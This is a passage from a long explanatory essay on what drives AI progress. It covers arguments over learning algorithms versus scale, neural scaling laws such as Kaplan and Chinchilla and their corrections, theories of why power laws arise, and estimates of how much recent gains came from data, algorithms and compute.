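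A short program can also take extremely long to run. A few lines of code are enough to try every possible program in order of length until one passes a given test. In principle this method can find any program, but if the right one is 1,000 bits long, it may have to try about $10^{301}$ candidates first. A learner's short code therefore doesn't guarantee that it will finish within the life of the universe, let alone on a gaming card. The shortness of the code doesn't support Byrnes's low figure for compute, which has to come from his estimate of what the brain does.

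A short program can still be hard to find. There are $2^{8000}$ different ways to fill a single kilobyte. Researchers don't search blindly, but their search can still take a long time. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey much of what makes modern language models work, yet it took many years of research to learn what to put in it. The length argument makes it more plausible that a few ideas are missing, but it doesn't show how soon people will find them or how much data and compute the result will need.

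### Researchers who want new ideas

The view that current learning algorithms are poor doesn't depend on Byrnes's numbers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025). To generalize is to apply what one has learned to new cases. Sutskever divided the recent past into an age of research, from about 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, and expected another age of research to follow. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he predicted that scaling models up a hundredfold would help but wouldn't transform what they can do. A large jump in ability from scale alone would be evidence against that prediction.

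He also thought the usual idea of artificial general intelligence set too high a standard, since a human being wouldn't meet it. People lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning throughout their lives. A passage quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (2025) compares the superintelligence he has in mind to a brilliant, very eager 15-year-old who knows little but is a great student. Such a system would still have to learn each job, so even if a new algorithm arrived suddenly, competence might spread over months or years as copies of the system went to work.

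Patel had already called the lack of continual learning a huge problem for language models, and he didn't expect anyone to solve it within a few years. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports more optimism at Anthropic, where the chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it seems and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Both sides agreed that the ability matters but differed over whether it needs a new kind of learner or more work on the present kind.

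Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, criticized language models in 2026 for a different reason. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that general methods that can use ever more compute, namely search and learning, eventually beat methods in which people build in their own knowledge. His criticism of language models follows fairly directly from this argument, although many readers took the essay as a case for scaling them up. Language models have scaled up learning, but they learn from human text, which is finite and second-hand. By that standard, they are still a way of putting human knowledge into a machine, and they do too little of the acting and searching that would produce new data.

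Some people conclude from all this that general AI must be far off. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes the inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026). He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which the time still to wait resembles the time already passed. If the last comparable advance came $a$ years ago, the chance of waiting more than another $s$ years is

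$$P(\text{wait}>s)=\frac{a}{a+s}$$

The median wait is then $a$, and there is a 25 percent chance that the advance comes within $a/3$. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a median wait of nine years and a 25 percent chance of another such advance within three. For something as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the figures are 16 years and about 5. A forecast whose only input is a date rests on very little evidence, but it does show that needing a new paradigm doesn't imply having a long time.

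Alexander also doesn't expect the sudden break that Byrnes does. He thinks that if language models stopped improving, the big laboratories would try the alternatives they already had and give the best one all their compute. Progress would then continue from where the old approach stopped, at about the same pace.

### How they explain the success of language models

Anyone who thinks the present learning algorithm is inadequate has to explain its success. Byrnes argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) that the models took in a vast structure of human ideas by imitating text, and that reinforcement learning then adjusted it slightly. He suggests that reinforcement learning may supply only 0.01 percent of the information even if it accounts for half of the training compute.

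He illustrates the difference by counting how far each stage raises the chance of success on some task:

$$\text{bits}=\log_2\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

In his made-up example, imitation raises a model's chance of success from about $10^{-100}$ to one in a thousand, a gain of 322 bits. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 90 percent, a gain of only 10 bits. He acknowledges that those 10 bits make the difference between a useless product and a useful one. A commenter objected that bits differ in value, since a model's general way of reasoning matters far more than knowing which pastry a Norwegian bakery is famous for, and might take up very few bits.

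Byrnes largely agrees with people like Betker and Morris, who credit the dataset for what language models can do, but he doesn't think every possible AI has to work that way. Language models got powerful quickly because they could copy what people knew, and he thinks this also limits them to roughly existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would start with nothing to copy and would look unimpressive for a long time, but in his view whatever let it reach the human level would also take it beyond that level.

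Language models have produced new results in mathematics, which seem hard to reconcile with this ceiling. Byrnes, who was thinking mainly of their work on the unit distance conjecture in geometry, replied that mathematicians with the right background could understand such results quickly, using concepts they already had. He compared this to being told a stranger's name, and contrasted it with the years a teenager would need to get from a first course in number theory to the frontier of the field. He thinks language models can't build new concepts of that depth. His view allows for a language model to solve even a famous problem using known ideas, but not to produce a proof that mathematicians would have to spend years learning to think about. The distinction is reasonable, but it has moved the limit a long way from what most people would have called existing human knowledge.

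### What would count against them

Byrnes believes that language models have a limit, but he admits that it's tricky to turn this into predictions about what future models will do. Still, he doesn't expect language models ever to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He is confident that they won't invent science and technology centuries beyond ours.

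Byrnes proposes a more practical test in his comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026). A language model would be trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it. It would then be given linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can consult while answering, and asked hard questions whose answers aren't in the books. Byrnes strongly predicts that it will fail. The concepts in linear algebra build on each other, and no one can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices. A person who works through a textbook for weeks changes her brain as she goes, so page 200 makes sense when she gets there. The model's weights stay fixed, so for each new token it has to work out the whole subject again in one pass through a limited number of layers.

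One commenter replied that the model can write notes to itself. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation that its early layers can use immediately, and build on that. Reinforcement learning might train it to write explanations that suit it especially well. Byrnes answered that such notes only make the textbook longer, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors to a complete newcomer in a single pass. The commenter agreed that current models would fail but thought larger ones could plausibly succeed.

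No one had run the experiment when Byrnes and the commenter argued about it in 2026. A failure would fit both positions, since the commenter also expects one for now. But a success would be strong evidence against Byrnes's position, because a language model would have learned a deep subject from reading alone, with no new learning algorithm.

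## The case that scale matters more than either

Lenat and Byrnes disagree about what AI lacks, but neither expects bigger computers to supply it. A third view is that existing learning methods are good enough to become generally capable with enough compute and data.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for this view is in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), where he reasoned from the falling price of computation. A researcher who uses the same computer throughout a project can often get better results by building in human knowledge of the problem. But over a slightly longer period, the same money buys far more computation. The built-in knowledge then adds little, while a general method that can use the extra computation keeps improving. Sutton now thinks, however, that language models rely too heavily on human text.

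His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, researchers had spent years trying to program an understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on searching deeply through possible moves.

Sutton also argued that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity. He agrees with Lenat that a capable mind contains a huge amount of knowledge, but thinks people shouldn't put it there themselves. He also agrees with the algorithm camp that the learner comes first, though his learner can be crude as long as it makes good use of more compute.

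The history is less one-sided than it sounds, because someone had to invent each general method that won. Sutton's argument is a good reason to prefer methods that improve with compute, but it doesn't show whether researchers already have the right one.

### The first scaling laws

Sutton didn't measure how much a given increase in compute buys. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this for language models. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text, taken from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The loss followed power laws, which means that multiplying an input by a fixed factor always multiplied the loss by another fixed factor. With $N$ for the number of weights, $D$ for the number of training tokens and $C$ for compute, they found

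$$L\propto N^{-0.076},\qquad L\propto D^{-0.095},\qquad L\propto C^{-0.050}$$

Each relation holds when the other inputs are plentiful or, for compute, when researchers divide it well between a larger model and longer training. Some of the trends held as the input grew more than ten-millionfold. The gains are steady but require large increases in scale. Doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by 5 percent, and ten times the compute lowers it by 11 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute, if the trend lasted that long. Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to flatten eventually, since no model can predict text perfectly.

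They also found that the network's shape made little difference when they kept the number of weights the same. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The LSTM, the leading design for text before the transformer, improved with size at a rate similar to the transformer's over a large range. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) report in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that its loss differed from the transformer's only by a constant factor.

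Design can matter more than this suggests, because a small difference in loss can be worth a lot of compute. With an exponent of 0.050, making up a 3 percent gap in loss takes about 1.8 times the compute, and making up a 10 percent gap takes nearly 7 times. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, which makes scale look dependable but also makes a modest improvement in design valuable.

### Chinchilla and its formula

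Kaplan and colleagues advised anyone with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers broadly followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the model and the amount of text should each be about 3.2 times as large. The results differed partly because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule, the plan for taking smaller steps as training goes on, for every run. This made training on less text look worse than it would have with a schedule of the right length. Most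 of the models Kaplan's group trained were also much smaller.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. It scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, more than 7 points above Gopher. The improvement came from dividing the compute better between model size and training data, which is arguably an algorithmic insight.

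They also fitted a formula to their results:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on limited text. The published constants are $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $a=0.34$ and $b=0.28$, with the loss in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

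For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of $1.69+0.08+0.16$, or about 1.94. Halving the data term requires doubling $D^{0.28}$, which takes $2^{1/0.28}\approx12$ times the data, or about 17 trillion tokens. The total loss would fall by only 4 percent, to 1.86. Halving the term again would take about 200 trillion tokens.

The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. They later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. They had also rounded $b$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about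 13 percent for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| $a$ | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| $b$ | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Data needed to halve the data term | 12 times as much | 6.7 times as much |

The new constants make extra data considerably more useful. They also agree better with how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which learned from 20 tokens per weight. That is close to the best ratio under the new constants, whereas the old ones implied about 70. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to results from another collection of web text, assuming that the two exponents were equal, and got 0.353 for both. On that estimate, halving the data term takes about seven times the data.

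Both sets of constants show that a bigger model can make up for a shortage of data only up to a point. If an infinitely large model were trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens, the model-size term would vanish but the data term would remain, leaving a loss of about 1.94 with the old constants or 1.95 with the new ones. Chinchilla, with only 70 billion weights, gets 1.94 or 1.97. "Scale" therefore has to include data as well as compute, and people who think knowledge is the limit can reasonably claim the data term as support for their view. But $D$ only counts tokens. The formula assumes a supply of fresh text of the same kind, and it doesn't describe what happens when the text gets better or covers something new.

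The formula is also less reliable outside the range of the experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew between the runs used to fit it and the runs it had to predict. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's. On one large set of runs, its error for larger models was about a third of the Hoffmann formula's, but the two did about equally badly on the farthest extrapolations. A forecaster can trust the general pattern of diminishing returns more than any particular loss the formula predicts for a model a thousand times larger.

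Developers no longer strictly follow the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on far more text costs less to run.

### How knowledge could produce a power law

One explanation for the power laws starts from the fact that some things appear in training data far more often than others. A model will read that Paris is the capital of France many thousands of times before it has read the name of some village's mayor often enough to learn it.

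Suppose that knowledge consists of separate pieces, and that the $k$th most common piece appears with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+z)}$. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law. Suppose also that the model learns a piece once it has seen it $\tau$ times. After $D$ tokens it has seen the $k$th piece about $Dk^{-(1+z)}$ times, ignoring a constant, so it has learned every piece up to number

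$$K=\left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(1+z)}$$

The extra loss comes from the rarer pieces that it hasn't learned. Adding up their frequencies gives

$$\sum_{k>K}k^{-(1+z)}\approx\frac{K^{-z}}{z}\propto D^{-z/(1+z)}$$

which is a power law. An exponent of 0.28 corresponds to a $z$ of about 0.39. With those numbers, twelve times the data halves the extra loss, as before, but the model has learned about six times as many pieces of knowledge. The loss falls slowly because each new piece is rarer than the last and so helps with fewer predictions. A small drop in loss could therefore hide a large increase in what the model knows.

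In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) derived the same exponent for a learner that only memorizes. It recalls the right answer for any item it has seen before and fails on the rest. It can't generalize, so its power law comes entirely from the frequencies in the data. With a fixed number of equally common items, the error instead falls exponentially. If the frequencies fall exponentially, the error falls roughly as $1/D$, much faster than the loss of real language models.

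Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied the idea to skills as well as facts. They called each separate piece a quantum and supposed that a network either has it or doesn't. To test this, they made an artificial task out of 500 smaller ones. The network received a string of zeros and ones in which the first 500 digits showed which subtask to do. It had to compute whether three particular digits among the remaining 100 added up to an odd or an even number. Some subtasks appeared much more often than others.

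The average loss fell smoothly as Michaud and colleagues enlarged the network or the training set, but this average combined hundreds of abrupt improvements on individual subtasks. The network failed at each subtask below a certain scale and succeeded above it, and more common subtasks generally needed less scale.

The results were less clear in real language models. Michaud and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of models of different sizes from the research group EleutherAI, on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it dropped at several. They suggest that predicting most tokens draws on many quanta. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a sudden improvement can be attributed to one quantum and a gradual improvement to many.

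A stricter test compares the exponents for model size and data. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, then $K$ is proportional to $N$ and the extra loss falls as $N^{-z}$. The two exponents in Hoffmann's formula should then satisfy $b=a/(1+a)$. With the original constants, this predicts a $b$ of 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. With the corrected ones, it predicts 0.26, but Besiroglu and colleagues estimate 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02, so the simple version of the theory does badly. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. It offers an alternative in which learning one skill sets off the next, like falling dominoes, and this model gives equal exponents for model size and training steps.

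Rare knowledge may still partly explain the curve. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derived power laws from Zipf's law for a very simple model with limited capacity, and their predictions closely matched experiments on real text. If rare knowledge explains much of the curve, it matters whether additional text is new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quanta theory to argue that training on the same corpus again creates no new rare skills.

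### Explanations from geometry and the structure of language

Other theories don't require knowledge to come in separate pieces. Sharma and Kaplan suppose that $d$ independent quantities capture everything about a text that helps predict the next token. Each text is then a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and nearby points have similar continuations. The network divides this space into small regions and fits a simple function in each.

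Making the regions half as wide takes $2^d$ times as many of them, and so about $2^d$ times as many weights. The extra loss shrinks with the fourth power of the width, which gives

$$L-E\propto N^{-4/d}$$

With $d=12$, for example, the exponent would be one third. On this account, a larger model makes finer distinctions everywhere rather than learning additional, separate facts and skills.

The theory worked well when Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate other networks whose number of dimensions they could control. It worked less well for GPT models. Their exponent of 0.076 implies a $d$ of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. The theory gives only a minimum for the exponent, so this mismatch doesn't refute it, but the theory didn't predict the curve either. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) developed the geometric account further and also traced the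 exponents to the number of dimensions in the data.

The two kinds of explanation may be compatible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a model in which the data can form either separate clusters, which behave like quanta, or a connected whole. It suggests that even when the clusters are separate, networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the scaling exponent for data from measurements of the text. They start from how much preceding text a model can use. The connection between two words weakens as they get further apart, and with little data a model can't distinguish a weak connection from chance, so more data lets it use words from further back.

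They measured how quickly the statistical connection between tokens weakens with distance ($\beta$) and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text ($\gamma$). The predicted exponent is $\gamma/(2\beta)$. For a collection of simple children's stories this gives $0.325/(2\times0.88)\approx0.185$, and for Wikipedia articles about 0.141. The theory has no adjustable constants, and both predictions were consistent with the curves of models they trained from scratch. Predicting the exponents this way is more impressive than fitting a curve afterwards, but the useful context in their experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, compared with more than 100,000 in the context windows of leading models.

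These theories differ on what a model gains as its loss falls, so the power law alone can't show that the model is accumulating separate pieces of knowledge. Cagnetta and colleagues also mention experiments that produced power laws from data with no power-law pattern.

### What a smooth curve leaves open

Abilities can arrive abruptly even while loss falls steadily, as Michaud's artificial task shows. Its average loss gave no sign of the abrupt changes underneath. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found a related effect during training, in which networks gradually built up useful internal features while still performing poorly, and then suddenly mastered the whole task. A forecast of the loss may therefore give little warning of when a particular skill, such as finding security flaws in software, will appear.

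A smooth curve also doesn't show that a better learning algorithm would be of little use. These curves come from experiments that mostly varied the size of one kind of learner and the amount of text. A better algorithm could reduce $B$, which would lower the data term by the same proportion at every scale, or raise $b$, which would make the curve steeper. If a new method raised $b$ from 0.28 to 0.5, cutting the data term to an eighth of its size would take 64 times as much data, rather than about 1,700 times. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves recommended looking for methods with larger exponents.

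Such methods might exist. On artificial data with a simple hierarchical structure, convolutional networks, an older design common in image recognition, can learn from less data than transformers. Cagnetta and colleagues think this hints at an undiscovered class of learners with steeper curves. But they also think many existing deep networks may share the same exponent and differ only in the constant factor. If so, years of new designs could easily leave the slope unchanged, which would fit the scale view. We can't tell from transformers' curves whether a brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes imagines would do better.

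### Scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky had both guessed how important compute was before any of these measurements. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, reviewed their collected debate and scored the predictions on which strong evidence had since appeared. It scored them by whose views would have left a reader less surprised by later events.

Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, which he had dismissed and Hanson had found promising. He also did better in expecting AI to arrive before computer copies of human brains. Hanson had thought the copies were slightly more likely to come first. Hanson did better in predicting that AI designs would become more alike, which would let developers share learned content and improvements.

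The post also sided with Hanson on compute, where Yudkowsky did especially badly. Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware, and estimated that a mind about as smart as a person's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. But Hanson was also far off when he called it "pure fantasy" during the debate to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could create human-level intelligence. Language models don't fully test that claim, but they came much closer to human-level intelligence than he led people to expect.

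The post left the importance of human knowledge undecided and gave Hanson a slight lead overall. Anyone who weighted Cyc heavily might call it a tie.

Readers disputed several of the verdicts, including the one on compute. One thought that sending the paper that introduced the transformer back to 2008 would have helped researchers more than sending modern AI chips, because they had little use for so much computing power at the time. The post's defense was that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, used methods that already existed. Its makers got it to work by training a much larger network on graphics chips. According to another comment, compute per training run grew more than 10,000-fold from 2012 to 2020, while algorithmic efficiency improved 44-fold on one image-recognition measure.

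AlexNet shows that some good methods needed enough compute to work well, but it doesn't show that the same methods with still more compute would have produced a modern language model. The growth figures show which input increased more, but people can increase an input a lot simply because they know how to buy it.

Some readers would also have agreed with Yudkowsky about sharing. Developers can usually merge two language models by averaging their weights only if the models started from the same partly trained network, and they train most large models from scratch. Others replied that developers can connect a vision model to a language model with fairly little training, or train a small model on the answers of a large one. It was unclear whether Yudkowsky meant improvements to the program that trains an AI or improvements that an AI makes to its own way of thinking. The second kind would be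 much harder to transfer.

One later reviewer thought that such arguments showed a problem with the predictions themselves, because a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people still can't agree on whether it came true. But a commenter who wanted to postpone judgment on most of the questions thought it was already clear that Yudkowsky had been right about very general AI designs and their early arrival, and that Hanson had been right about the importance of compute and large investments. The scale view needs both points, and neither man had combined them.

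## How much of past progress came from data and how much from algorithms

Researchers can estimate the compute used to train a model from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. They can't measure as directly how much its learning algorithm or data improved on those of earlier models. They usually infer the improvement from how much less compute newer models need to match older ones, and most have called the result algorithmic progress.

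### Estimating gains from existing models

An estimate needs each model's release date, its training compute and some measure of its ability. The simplest method picks a level of performance, finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. An Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho instead starts from two models with about the same training compute, GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which does much better on MMLU. It compares this improvement with the improvement earlier GPT models got from extra compute, and estimates a two- to fivefold gain per year.

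The method can go badly wrong when it uses only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models, a fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million times, in a year.

Another method fits one formula to many models. Ho and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which is the usual starting point for later work. They used Hoffmann's formula for the loss, but let a model's weights $N$ and training tokens $D$ count for more the later it appeared:

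$$N_{\text{eff}}=N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)},\qquad D_{\text{eff}}=D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the year of publication, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ are the yearly rates of improvement. *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted the formula to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months for the compute needed to reach a given loss, a gain of 2.7 times a year. The paper's first version gave a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version gives a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months, so the yearly gain could be anywhere from 1.5 to 64 times.

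At the central rate, algorithmic gains from 2014 to 2023 compound to a factor of about 22,000, while the compute that developers used grew about a millionfold. By another calculation in the study, larger models and more text account for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance, and algorithms for 5 to 40 percent. No two models in the dataset directly show a gain near 22,000, so that figure depends on the trend holding for nine years.

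### Why "algorithmic progress" includes data

In this study, Ho and colleagues count more text as scale but better text as algorithmic progress. Suppose one lab removes the junk from its corpus so that its model learns twice as much from each token, and another lab gets the same gain by inventing a better optimizer. Both labs have doubled $D_{\text{eff}}$, and the formula doesn't separate the gain from data from the gain from the optimizer. Ho and colleagues listed this as a limitation.

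Better data could account for a large share of past progress. For the change from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, Ho and colleagues attributed 16.8 percent of the improvement to more efficient use of data and only 2.1 percent to more efficient use of weights. Ho later wrote that this fits the idea that better data accounted for most of the improvement, but considered it weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the result.

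To separate the effects of data and algorithms, researchers need a measure of data quality. Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality score to Hoffmann's formula and tested it by putting controlled amounts of noise into the training text. The loss changed predictably with the score, and better data could partly make up for a smaller model. Scoring data is much harder when the experimenters haven't added the faults themselves, as with the web pages used to train GPT-3.

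### Higher estimates and wide error ranges

Later studies included newer models and measured ability on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number $C$ for each model. They then assumed that

$$C=k\ln F+b$$

where $F$ is training compute, $k$ is how much capability extra compute brings, and $b$ is the quality of everything else. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. Their averages were $\Delta b=0.297$ and $k=0.168$, which gives a gain of about 6 times a year.

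The weak point is $k$, which Ho and colleagues estimated from twelve models in three families of Meta's Llama. Each family used one recipe at several sizes. The first Llama family implies a fivefold gain per year, Llama 2 a fourfold gain, and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain. With statistical uncertainty included, the yearly gain ranges from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out.

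Aaron Scher got still higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. Scher estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach each of a dozen capability levels fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold, but individual estimates ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

These rates measure how quickly a developer can reproduce a capability with less compute after another developer has reached it. The follower knows that it can be done and may be able to train on the leader's outputs, as DistilBERT did with BERT's. Followers can therefore catch up quickly without any new learning algorithm, and their speed doesn't show how much further the leader could get with the same compute.

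A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two models known for wasting compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the results. Scher removed both and got a median of 16 again, but the weighted average fell to 44. The commenter accepted that the objection was wrong but still thought such a large drop was a sign of an unreliable method. Their forecasts for the following year were fairly close. Scher expected a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match a recent DeepSeek model, and the commenter expected about a 13-fold fall.

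| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, mostly pretraining | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 20 (overall judgment) | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI | All training, Ho's overall judgment | 10 | 2 to 50 |

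Some of the ranges are statistical intervals and others are personal judgments, so they don't all mean the same thing. They may also share a bias. Ho's essay credits Parker Whitfill with pointing out that the 2024 study treats all labs as equally efficient at any given time. If the labs with the most compute also have the best algorithms and data, the fit will overstate compute's contribution. If smaller labs are more efficient, the fit will understate it. Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the study's estimate.

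People inside AI companies give similar figures, but it isn't always clear what they count. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithms improved efficiency about fourfold a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suspects that this includes some double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it uses drops from 60 to 40 percent. If its engineers then raise the share back to 60 percent, they may call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But an outsider who sees only that the company has more chips and still uses 60 percent of their capacity has already counted that gain as growth in compute.

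### Millidge's argument for data

A gain of ten times a year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe, since the two designs aren't very different. Some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs, which may explain part of the gap, but Ho thinks better data explain much of it. He thinks the AI researcher Beren Millidge has made the best case for this.

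Millidge argues that people should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data, because the usual split into compute and algorithms misclassifies data. Few recent algorithmic changes had a massive effect. The main exception is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and even that depends heavily on having suitable problems. Alibaba's Qwen3 uses nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to its training data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger corpus that included a great deal of model-generated mathematics, code and question-answering.

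The contributions of data and algorithms are hard to compare cleanly because using more data also means using more compute. The result also depends on the tests. Millidge expects that Llama 2 knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. Developers now collect data for the kinds of questions that benchmarks contain, so better data will improve benchmark results more than performance on a random selection of human tasks.

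Spending on data supports the argument too. Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire people to produce and label training data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars a year. Much of the money pays doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems and show their reasoning. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of Feigenbaum's time, except that experts now provide examples and training turns those examples into a program. The need for so much of this work made Millidge expect general AI somewhat later, because a system with the right way of learning shouldn't need experts to cover every task.

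Millidge also proposed testing this directly by using the same compute to train an old design and a new one on both old and new data. Patel and Han later ran a larger version of that experiment.

### Crossing model recipes with corpora

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings) and one public corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The 2019 corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 corpus was Ultra-FineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick the text most likely to improve a model from scrapes of the whole web.

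They trained combinations of these recipes and corpora at several budgets up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They couldn't compare the models by loss because the models had learned from different text. Instead, they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. To reduce noise in the scores, they repeated runs with different random starting points.

At the largest budget, six years of improvement cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes. Those are efficiency gains of about 51 percent a year from data and 24 percent a year from recipes. On a logarithmic scale, data supplied about two-thirds of the combined gain. Even if the two gains multiplied in full, the total would be a factor of 44, or 1.9 times a year, well below the estimates from observed models.

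The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. A simple model in which each recipe and each corpus adds a fixed number of points,

$$\text{score}\approx\text{baseline}+\text{recipe effect}+\text{data effect}$$

explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. A developer could therefore have put a 2025 corpus into a 2019 recipe and got most of the benefit without waiting for a better design.

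Patel and Han think model research still mattered, mainly because it made larger training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, or the chips can run out of memory. A method that prevents this may save nothing at $10^{19}$ FLOP but be essential at $10^{25}$. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), which Patel and Han link to, similarly rejects the idea that such research is mostly a search for small reductions in loss. If they are right, some of what the earlier studies counted as growth in compute depended on algorithms.

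They also suspect that careful selection helps small models most. A small network has limited capacity, and junk text uses up some of it, whereas a large network can absorb nearly everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to train on dozens of times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) supports this for training runs with a lot of compute and little data. In its experiments, training on unfiltered data worked best with enough compute, and large models even benefited from text that most developers would discard.

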